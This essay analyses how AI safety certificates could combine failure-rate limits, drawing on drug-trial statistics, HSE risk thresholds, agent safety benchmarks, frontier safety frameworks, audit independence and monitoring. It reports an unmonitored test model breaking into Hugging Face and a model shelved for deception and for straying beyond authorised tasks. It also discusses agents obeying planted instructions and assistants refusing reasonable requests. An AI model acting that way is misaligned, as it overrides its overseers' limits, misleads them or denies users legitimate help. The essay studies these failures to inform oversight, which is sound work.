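In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, Lindley (1998) argued that a regulator has to accept or reject a copy of an existing drug, and should choose the action with the better expected consequences. He was objecting to Berger and Hsu (1996), who had proposed more powerful tests for such copies. A significance test limits the chance of accepting a bad copy, but it doesn't weigh that mistake against rejecting a good one. It also ignores how far outside the acceptable limits a bad copy is.

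Lindley's method starts with a loss function, L(θ). This is the loss from accepting the copy instead of rejecting it, when the true difference between the two drugs is θ. The loss is negative if accepting is better, zero at the regulator's limit and positive beyond it. Lindley used an upside-down bell curve:

L(θ) = A − (A + B) exp(−θ² / 2c²)

The loss is −B (a gain of B) when the drugs are identical, and it levels off at A when they are very different. The constant c makes the loss zero at the limit. After the trial, the regulator averages L(θ) over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities, and accepts the copy if the average is negative.

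In Lindley's example, the limit is a difference of 1 in either direction, A is 0.95 and B is 0.05. Accepting a very different drug is therefore 19 times as bad as rejecting an identical one. After the trial, the uncertainty about the true difference has a standard deviation of 0.2. Lindley's rule accepts the copy if the estimated difference is less than 0.98, while the standard pair of one-sided tests at an alpha of 5 percent requires it to be less than about 0.67.

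The gap comes from the shape of the loss near the limit. When a trial is precise, the standard test gives the same results as a loss that jumps from −0.05 to 0.95 at the limit. The average of that loss is negative only if the copy has more than a 95 percent chance of being within the limits. With the bell-curve loss, a copy just outside the limit is hardly worse than one just inside, so uncertainty about which side it is on matters little.

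The same thing can happen with an AI metric. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent failure rate, and the authority thinks an assistant's true rate is 0.9 percent with 90 percent probability and 1.1 percent with 10 percent probability. If the loss jumps at the limit, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.05, so the authority refuses to certify the assistant. If the loss is proportional to the distance from the limit, exceeding it by 0.1 percentage points is only as bad as staying 0.1 points below it is good. The authority then certifies the assistant, because the rate is nine times as likely to be below the limit as above it.

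Lindley considered the jump unrealistic, although he thought his own curve might be too gradual and preferred something in between. His objection also holds for AI, because a failure rate of 1.1 percent does only about a tenth more harm than a rate of 1 percent. A fixed limit therefore needs a different justification, such as people's right to protection or the likelihood that developers will argue that every narrow miss is negligible.

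Lindley's argument is also weaker when several parties have different interests. He claims only that expected loss is the right guide for a single decision-maker. In drug regulation, he wants the company and the regulator to agree on a loss function and declare it openly. With an AI certificate, the developer profits from approval while other people may suffer the worst harms, so a loss function the developer helped negotiate could undervalue those harms.

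### How a steep loss becomes a limit

Lindley's method extends to several quantities if the decision-maker can say which combinations of results are equally bad. A simple family of rules shows the range of possibilities. Divide each failure rate p by its limit L, raise the result to a power k, and certify the system if

(p₁/L₁)ᵏ + (p₂/L₂)ᵏ + … + (pₙ/Lₙ)ᵏ ≤ n

A system that meets all n limits always passes, because each term is then at most 1. If a system never fails on the other metrics, its failure rate on one metric can reach n^(1/k) times the limit. With four metrics and limits of 1 percent, the results are:

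| Power k | Highest failure rate allowed on one metric |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.15% |
| 100 | 1.01% |

With k at 1, this is the averaged score. If the invented assistant's observed rates are its true ones, it passes with a total of 2.6. With k at 2, its total is 4.9 and it fails, almost entirely because of its crisis advice. As k rises, the rule approaches a separate limit on every metric. An authority can also make the loss steep for only one harm. With a power of 10 on the weapons term and 1 on the other three, help with weapons can't exceed 1.15 percent, but dangerous crisis advice can still reach 4 percent.

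A fixed limit is therefore an extreme kind of loss function, so someone who favours weighing total harm can accept a fixed limit on a harm that nothing else could outweigh.

The steepness determines how large a miss the authority forgives, and the size of the loss determines how sure it must be that the system is within the limit. Suppose certifying a system within the weapons limit brings a gain of 1, and certifying one over the limit brings a loss of 19. The authority should then certify only if the probability of a breach is below 5 percent, or below 0.1 percent if the loss is 999. An authority that uses the same alpha for help with weapons and for false reports in effect treats the two mistakes as about equally bad.

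### Minimum standards followed by weighing

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats risks above a certain level as unacceptable whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Below that level, people tolerate risks in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that those responsible keep the risks as low as reasonably practicable. For the risk of death, the upper limit of the tolerable range is about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. Below about 1 in a million a year, HSE usually asks for no further action unless reasonably practicable measures are available. It describes these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely decide a case, because most industries do much better. In June 2025, HSE said it had no intention of changing the framework's principles.

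An AI authority could copy this structure, using limits to rule out the worst systems and weighing to give developers a reason to keep improving. The weighing would still need limits, as a cancer trial design shows. *A staggered seamless dose-optimization design for co-developing monotherapy and combination therapy* (2026) uses an efficacy criterion together with a score for each treatment. A patient counts for 100 points if the treatment works without toxicity, 60 if it works with toxicity, 40 if it neither works nor is toxic, and 0 if it is toxic and doesn't work. An extra 2 percentage points of response therefore make up for 3 of toxicity. A treatment that worked but was toxic in every patient would score 60, more than the 40 for one that did nothing.

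B Corp certification, which recognises companies for their social and environmental performance, used to require 80 points overall. Under the new standards, companies have to meet requirements on seven topics, including climate, human rights and fair work, so strong areas can no longer make up for weak ones, as Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification of businesses* (2025) reports. The change removed a way to recognise companies that do more than the minimum. B Lab, which runs the scheme, considered an "exceeds" category but left it out, and says it is still looking for ways to recognise strong performance.

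Other rules put the requirements in order of priority. In *BMW* (2026), a design for mid-stage drug trials, researchers test toxicity only after the drug has shown that it works, and they can then run the toxicity test at the full significance level (alpha). This order saves effort without allowing a trade-off, because a drug that works but fails the toxicity test still fails the trial. By contrast, a ranking that used toxicity only to break ties could approve a very toxic drug for being slightly more effective.

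FDA requires a drug to be effective and weighs most of its harms against its benefits. According to FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a company must provide substantial evidence that its drug works and show that the benefits outweigh the risks. FDA compares the two in a structured written judgement, without a numerical score. It may accept greater risks for a serious disease with few treatments, but only if the drug meets the standard for effectiveness. Under the law that requires this framework, using it doesn't change the criteria for approval.

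Weighing harms against benefits suits most drugs because the patient who risks the side effects may also benefit. FDA also considers risks to other people, such as opioid misuse and overdose among those who were never prescribed the drug. An assistant's help with weapons is closer to the opioid case, since the victims don't benefit from the assistant.

### Testing benefit and harm together

Some recent trial designs test benefit and toxicity together but keep them separate. *Hypothesis Testing for Two-Arm Proportions with Two Binary Endpoints* (2026) compares a new treatment with a control and declares success only if the new treatment raises both the proportion of patients who respond and the proportion who avoid toxicity by enough.

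In one example, researchers want to detect a 30-percentage-point improvement in the response rate of older lung cancer patients and a 20-percentage-point reduction in severe toxicity. With 56 patients in each group, the treatment must have at least six more successes than the control on both outcomes. This design has an 85 percent chance of detecting improvements of that size.

These designs permit an error of 15 percent, which may be reasonable for deciding which drugs to study further but is too lenient for a final certificate. Detecting 20-point improvements on both outcomes with 75 percent power requires 63 patients in each group, or about 95 if the permitted error is lowered to 5 percent.

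*BOP2-ENR* (2026), a design for trials with several groups of patients, sets a separate threshold for toxicity and requires evidence of safety within each group. Good results in one group can't make up for toxicity in another. An AI authority could apply the same principle to languages or age groups. The paper's terminology could confuse anyone borrowing the design, because it calls two endpoints "co-primary" when success on either is enough, while the FDA uses the term when both must succeed.

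### Severity, reversibility and who bears the harm

The more severe a harm is, the less likely good results elsewhere are to outweigh it. HSE has a separate criterion for industrial accidents that could kill many people at once. It proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the expected frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

Reversibility matters because the authority can withdraw a mistaken certificate in time if early failures are visible and people can undo the damage. HSE requires stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, especially if the consequences could be irreversible or affect future generations. FDA considers whether doctors can predict, monitor or prevent a side effect.

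A limit is also easier to justify when the people at risk haven't chosen the risk or don't share in the benefits. HSE's upper limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. FDA is likely to tolerate less risk from preventive medicines, which healthy people may take. HSE also warns that even when the average risk is low, it can fall unfairly on the young, the elderly or other vulnerable people.

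By these tests, help with weapons clearly needs a compulsory limit, and so does dangerous advice to people in crisis, who are vulnerable and may suffer irreversible harm. Whether obeying planted instructions needs one depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only summarises web pages may produce a bad summary, while one that controls a bank account could send away someone's savings. A single false report may be easy to correct, but people rely on the assistant's reports to notice other failures, which is a good reason to limit false reports too. An occasional rude reply meets none of these tests, so it could go into a score.

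### What the metric measures

A compulsory limit on a serious harm is useful only if its metric measures that harm. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's behaviour are safe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys planted instructions, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

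R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

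Wang and colleagues found that whether R-Judge measured safety or general capability depended on which of its scores they used. They compared model rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with results on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The share of safe records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU results.

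The benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best safety score on AgentHarm but labelled only 4 percent of R-Judge's safe records as safe. It was also among the weakest at resisting planted instructions. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to complete the task. A developer could mistake this for a safeguard, and a more capable successor that attempted harmful tasks just as often would score worse.

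AgentHarm agreed fairly well with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests written to get around their safeguards. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, but with only 19 models the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97. This agreement suggests that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests reasonably well, but it is little evidence about other kinds of safety. Each model ran each benchmark only once, and the models are older than those developers now seek to release. Before making a metric compulsory, an authority should still check whether a program that always refuses, or always answers "unsafe", would pass it.

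### Shortening the list

Drug companies have a similar interest in questioning which tests are necessary. Offen and colleagues, an industry team that wanted to relax alpha for co-primary endpoints, preferred to have fewer of them. They proposed that endpoints should be co-primary only if they are interchangeable, meaning that if one has a p-value of 0.01 and the other 0.06, swapping the results should not change the verdict on the drug. They also argued that experts' inability to choose among endpoints is a poor reason to require them all.

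For migraine, they suggested making pain the only primary endpoint, because patients ranked it above other symptoms. The drug would still have to show a "trend" on the other symptoms, for example by passing at an alpha of 5 percent instead of 2.5 percent. If endpoints are correlated above 0.9, they would let researchers choose one or combine them.

Some of this advice applies to AI. Two sets of prompts that test the same failure may not need separate limits. But even when two tests' results are highly correlated across models, a particular model may pass one and fail the other, and certifiers most need to catch such models. Failing the swap test is also a weak reason to drop a safety metric, because an authority may care more about help with weapons than about false reports and still want a limit on both.

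The greater danger is that developers will use the argument for a shorter list to remove the metrics they expect to fail. Suppose an assistant fails 0.2 percent of the time on three metrics and 2.2 percent of the time on crisis advice. With 1,000 attempts per metric, it has almost no chance of passing all four tests. Dropping the crisis metric raises its chance of certification to 85 percent. An assistant that fails 0.2 percent of the time on all four metrics gains far less, since its chance rises only from 81 to 85 percent. When a developer presses hard to drop a metric, the authority should ask how the developer's system performs on that metric.

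The authority should therefore choose the compulsory metrics before it sees any results and publish its reasons. If it later removes a metric from the compulsory list, it can still require developers to measure and report that metric.

### Excessive refusal

An assistant that refuses every request would pass most safety tests. Reynolds points out that a score based only on whether a model refused or answered can't show whether the model was safe, over-cautious, incapable or confused. In his small pilot, 46 of 54 outputs complied with policy but only 36 fully succeeded at the task, so at least ten complied without fully succeeding.

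Under the earlier tests, most excessive refusals don't justify a mandatory limit. The harm is usually mild, and the user can see it and ask elsewhere. An authority could set limits on serious harms and then, among the versions that meet them, prefer the one that refuses the fewest reasonable requests. That would prevent a developer from using greater helpfulness to make up for a few more weapons failures.

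Someone in crisis who gets no answer may not ask again, so an authority could count an unhelpful refusal as a failure on the crisis metric, alongside dangerous advice. For weapons, a strict limit on refusing ordinary chemistry questions might conflict with the limit on dangerous help, so that no system could meet both. The authority could instead set a looser limit on refusals that still excludes a system that refuses nearly everything.

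The two goals may conflict less often than they seem to. Among the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising safe records on R-Judge (correlation −0.64). Across all 18 models, there was almost no correlation (0.02). This evidence is indirect, because judging records isn't the same as refusing requests, but it gives an authority some reason to ask for both before assuming that developers must choose between them.

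## How do today's AI release and certification rules combine their results?

Developers of the most capable AI models already have written rules for deciding what to release. Most of these rules are frontier safety frameworks, in which a company lists the catastrophic risks it tests for and the safeguards each risk requires. The frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which describe what a dangerous model could do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds such thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two other developers, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, but most developers do not.

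A capability threshold, unlike a limit on a failure rate, marks the point at which a model could cause great harm if its safeguards failed. A developer may still release a model that crosses the threshold if the safeguards are strong enough.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI decide

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets thresholds for four threats: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by AI systems with unintended goals, and AI that automates or greatly speeds up research. It describes the thresholds mostly in words. For example, a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The automated-research threshold includes some figures, such as a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but the policy does not state any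 of the four thresholds as an acceptable probability of harm.

For each threat, Anthropic's experts assess the risk that remains after safeguards. They then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If the case for going ahead rests largely on Anthropic adding little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision.

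This procedure examines the threats separately, as an all-must-pass rule would, but the last step allows benefits to outweigh a poor result. The original policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

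OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but OpenAI gives no figure for how probable such an incident may be.

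OpenAI combines its evidence in two stages. It first runs automated tests and compares the results with preset thresholds that signal when a model may have reached a higher tier of risk. It then considers those results alongside expert testing, outside evaluations and the quality of the tests themselves, and reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment". A high score therefore prompts an investigation but does not determine the model's risk tier by itself. OpenAI is still developing its approach to manipulation and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand, so it has no settled limit that a model could fail for that risk.

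When evidence about a capability is unclear, OpenAI leans towards caution. It treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or prompts may bring out more. It has also treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. This presumption of danger applies only to the model's capabilities, and OpenAI still relies on judgement to decide whether the safeguards are strong enough.

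### The EU Code, Google DeepMind and AILuminate

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, each developer defines measurable risk tiers and decides, with a safety margin, whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Because developers set the tiers themselves, two companies could pass under different limits.

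Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) comes closest to an all-must-pass rule. Before a model's general release, an internal governance body must approve a safety case for every critical capability level the model has reached. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and the body still uses judgement to decide whether to approve each one.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, takes a more numerical approach with AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots' answers to hazardous prompts. In version 1.0, from December 2024, a chatbot earns the top grade, Excellent, if it gives unacceptable answers to fewer than 0.1 percent of prompts. The other grades are relative to a reference system built from open models. A chatbot is graded Good if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as the reference. If the reference gave dangerous crisis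 advice 3 percent of the time, the invented assistant's 2.2 percent would fall in the Good range, even though it is more than twice the certificate's limit.

| Rule | What it measures | Numerical limits | How results combine | Who decides | Starting assumption and unclear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Large-scale risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Measurable tiers that each developer sets | Each risk and the overall risk must be acceptable | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | The developer must justify the risk and add a safety margin |
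| Anthropic | Four catastrophic threats | Few; thresholds are mostly in words | A judgement on each threat, then on overall risk and benefits | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The company reports whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold |
| OpenAI | Dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them | Preset test scores that prompt further review | A holistic judgement on the evidence for each risk | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | The company has presumed capabilities that it could not rule out |
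| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Mostly in words | A safety case for each level reached | Internal governance body | Early-warning tests should raise an alert before a model reaches a level |
| AILuminate | Unacceptable answers in 12 hazard categories | 0.1 percent for the top grade, ratios to a reference for the rest | An overall grade and one for each hazard | MLCommons, using fixed grade bands | No presumption; the measured rate sets the grade |

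The invented assistant could satisfy both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks despite its crisis results, because the catastrophic risks they cover do not include dangerous advice to one person at a time. A favourable catastrophic-risk report therefore does not show that a system is safe in general. Anthropic handles other harms under separate policies, which might still stop the assistant's release.

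### Three decisions from 2026

Companies can act on inconclusive evidence, as OpenAI did with its Astra model. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused work on the model. On 1 September, after more tests, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have treated Astra as less dangerous than it was for another 25 days.

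An earlier incident showed the weakness of basing precautions on a company's own estimate of what a model can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error.

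In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the decision to alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model fell short of company standards, reportedly showing more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Poor results on behaviour can therefore stop a release. But the reported problems are consistent with a fixed limit on each behaviour, an unfavourable comparison with earlier models, or an overall judgement. Outsiders need to know which OpenAI used, because they can know what the next model has to achieve only if the limit is fixed.

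In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Outsiders can't check the judgement against a number, because the question is whether the model can stand in for world-leading experts. Under the July version of its policy, Anthropic decides whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, but the policy doesn't specify how sure it must be. For Astra, OpenAI instead asked whether it could rule the capability out, so two companies with the same evidence could reach opposite verdicts.

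### A public failure rate and a separate test

The two-stage scheme that Levy and Perl proposed in April 2026 would leave companies less discretion, because a public authority would set the limit before any testing. Their worked example is an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. It borrows aviation's limit for the most serious failures, one per billion hours of operation. For several causes of failure, such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, the scheme adds up the failure rates:

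ω₁p₁ + ω₂p₂ + … + ωₖpₖ ≤ δ

Here δ (delta) is the acceptable failure probability, and each weight ω (omega) is the estimated frequency of a condition in use. The authority also sets a budget for each cause so that the weighted budgets total at most δ.

The invented assistant's verdict depends on whether the authority enforces those budgets or only the total. Suppose that δ is 1 percent, that 5 percent of conversations involve someone in crisis and that one in 1,000 involves a request about weapons. If only the total counts, the assistant passes easily, because the dangerous crisis advice adds just 0.11 percentage points. Helping with every weapons request would add only 0.1 points. Situations are weighted by how common they are, so rare requests hardly count, however severe the harm. A separate budget of 1 percent for each kind of failure would catch the crisis advice, but the authority would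 then be using an all-must-pass rule.

The proposed test also suits cameras better than language models. It makes small random changes to an input and assumes that the model's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely follows a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment. That assumption often fails for random typing errors in text. In one evaluation the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures, but the formal guarantee no longer held. When the assumption fails, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the certified range of inputs or testing every input in it. The test covers only random failures, so it could not certify the assistant against instructions that attackers deliberately plant.

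The final step requires a great deal of data. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin to the average failure rate observed in n samples:

margin = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

With 1,000 pass-or-fail attempts and an alpha of 5 percent, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so even an assistant with no failures would not meet a 1 percent limit. It would need almost 15,000 attempts without a failure, compared with 299 under the exact calculation. For a limit of one in a billion and 99 percent confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. An authority could separate the public choice from the technical test, as Levy and Perl do, and use exact bounds for each metric.

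### Grading the audit by its weakest part

A test result is also only as trustworthy as the people, tools and records behind it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three kinds of independence:

- Who controls the auditor, from the developer's own team to a body that someone else appoints and pays.
- How many technical components, such as the underlying model, the auditor's AI tools share with the system under audit.
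- How hard it would be for the developer or others to alter the evidence without detection.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Suppose the developer pays an outside firm to test the assistant, so the audit gets a 2 for control. If the firm uses a grader built on the assistant's own model, the audit gets a 0 for that, and if it relies on logs the developer could edit, it gets a 1. The overall grade is then 0. An average would be 1, which would partly hide the problem with the grader.

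Adding more graders of the same kind would not solve that problem. Suppose every grader from the assistant's model family misses the same 10 percent of dangerous answers, and each independently misses 20 percent of the rest. One grader then misses 28 percent of dangerous answers. If one grader's flag is enough to catch an answer, five graders still miss just over 10 percent, and adding more cannot bring the rate below 10 percent. A grader from another family might catch some of the answers they all miss.

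Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure comes from a mathematical model with assumed values, so it is weak evidence about real audits. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. This should improve the first kind of independence, but the grade on this scale would still depend on the other two kinds.

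The grade describes the audit and does not certify the system. A grade of 0 would be a good reason to distrust the assistant's clean result on weapons, because the grader may have missed failures. Even then, the 22 pieces of dangerous crisis advice would be hard to dismiss, since a developer has little motive to invent them.

### Pass, fail or not estimable

A test may also fail to produce usable evidence. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) study systems whose behaviour determines what a tester can observe. For example, an agent that never opens a web page can't obey an instruction hidden there. They give a separate verdict of pass, fail or not estimable to each hypothesis about how the test works. They also report safety separately and refuse to combine the results into one scientific verdict.

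Zhu and Chang tested this protocol in a simulation of 24 components at three levels of demand, which made 72 combinations. Seventeen lacked enough reference data, and one more lacked enough data for a comparison. They reported these 18 as abstentions so that missing evidence would not count as good performance. For safety, they measured how often the method falsely reported a fault in a healthy component. It made this error for none of the 20 components it could assess, which gave a 95 percent upper bound of 13.9 percent on the error rate, within the 20 percent they had allowed in advance. That limit was suitable for an experiment but would be far too loose for most safety certificates.

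The invented assistant would get three passes and one fail. But if it had opened the page with the planted instruction in only 300 of its 1,000 tasks, its two failures would give an upper bound of about 2.1 percent for those 300 tasks, compared with 0.63 percent for all 1,000. If the certificate's limit applied to those 300 tasks, the result would be inconclusive. If the assistant had opened no pages, the rate would be not estimable.

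The developer can use these labels to decide what to do next. A developer needs a safer system after a fail, more attempts after an inconclusive result, and a better test when the rate is not estimable. The authority still has to make one decision, and if it presumes the system is dangerous, it should withhold the certificate in all three cases. Otherwise a developer could gain by submitting a test that never gave the system a chance to fail.

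A few missing results need not block a certificate if the worst case would still pass. The assistant failed once on weapons, and the rule allows four failures. With three of the 1,000 results missing, it would pass even if all three were failures, but with four missing it might not. To make such checks possible, Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to include whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the tester excluded and why. They cite a web-monitoring project in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the software's size limit. The records were authentic, but they may have covered only part of each page.

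### Systems that change every week

The most practical objection to fixed certificates is that developers change their systems too often. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer who updated an assistant weekly would need 52 certificates a year. If each version had an 81 percent chance of passing the 1,000-attempt test, like the good assistant in the earlier example, about ten would fail by chance each year. A developer with unsafe versions would also get 52 chances to pass by luck, unless the authority limited the error rate over the whole series.

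Larger automated tests would partly resolve this objection. With 1,450 attempts per metric and eight failures allowed, the same good assistant would fail less than once a year on average. Levy and Perl note that retesting under their scheme requires no access to a model's internal workings, so it could be part of a developer's normal release process. The authority would not have to debate the limits again each week, but it would have to keep supplying new prompts so that developers couldn't tune their systems to the old ones. Developers could keep the last certified version in service while a new one awaited its result, so the delay would matter mainly for urgent repairs, which might need an emergency procedure.

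Another reply is to retest only after important changes. Levy and Perl would require it after a material update or a change in how people use the system. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and adds an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed. This saves work, but increased capability is a poor trigger for retesting under a certificate like the invented one. An update could make an assistant more willing to follow planted instructions without making it more capable. Small losses could also add up without any single change triggering a test.

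Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, at regular intervals. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would continuously check for changes in settings and behaviour. For the assistant, the conditions might include its model version, standing instructions and tools. Connecting it to a bank account would then end the certificate at once, even if the model had not changed.

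Reviews can also begin before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

Continuous monitoring is possible but expensive. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new system checks every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds about 20 percent to computing costs. Even a quick alert may come too late to prevent irreversible harm, so monitoring can't replace pre-release tests for failures such as help with weapons.

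An alarm also doesn't prove that a system has become unsafe. In Zhu and Chang's simulation, a monitor raised alarms in 29 of 45 batches of data that contained no faults, or 64 percent. All 29 came from the two levels of demand that differed from the monitor's reference data, and it raised none in the 15 batches at the level that matched. The monitor had correctly detected that conditions had changed. If crisis conversations with the assistant suddenly doubled or took a new form, an alarm should lead to a new crisis test with up-to-date prompts, even if the developer had changed nothing.
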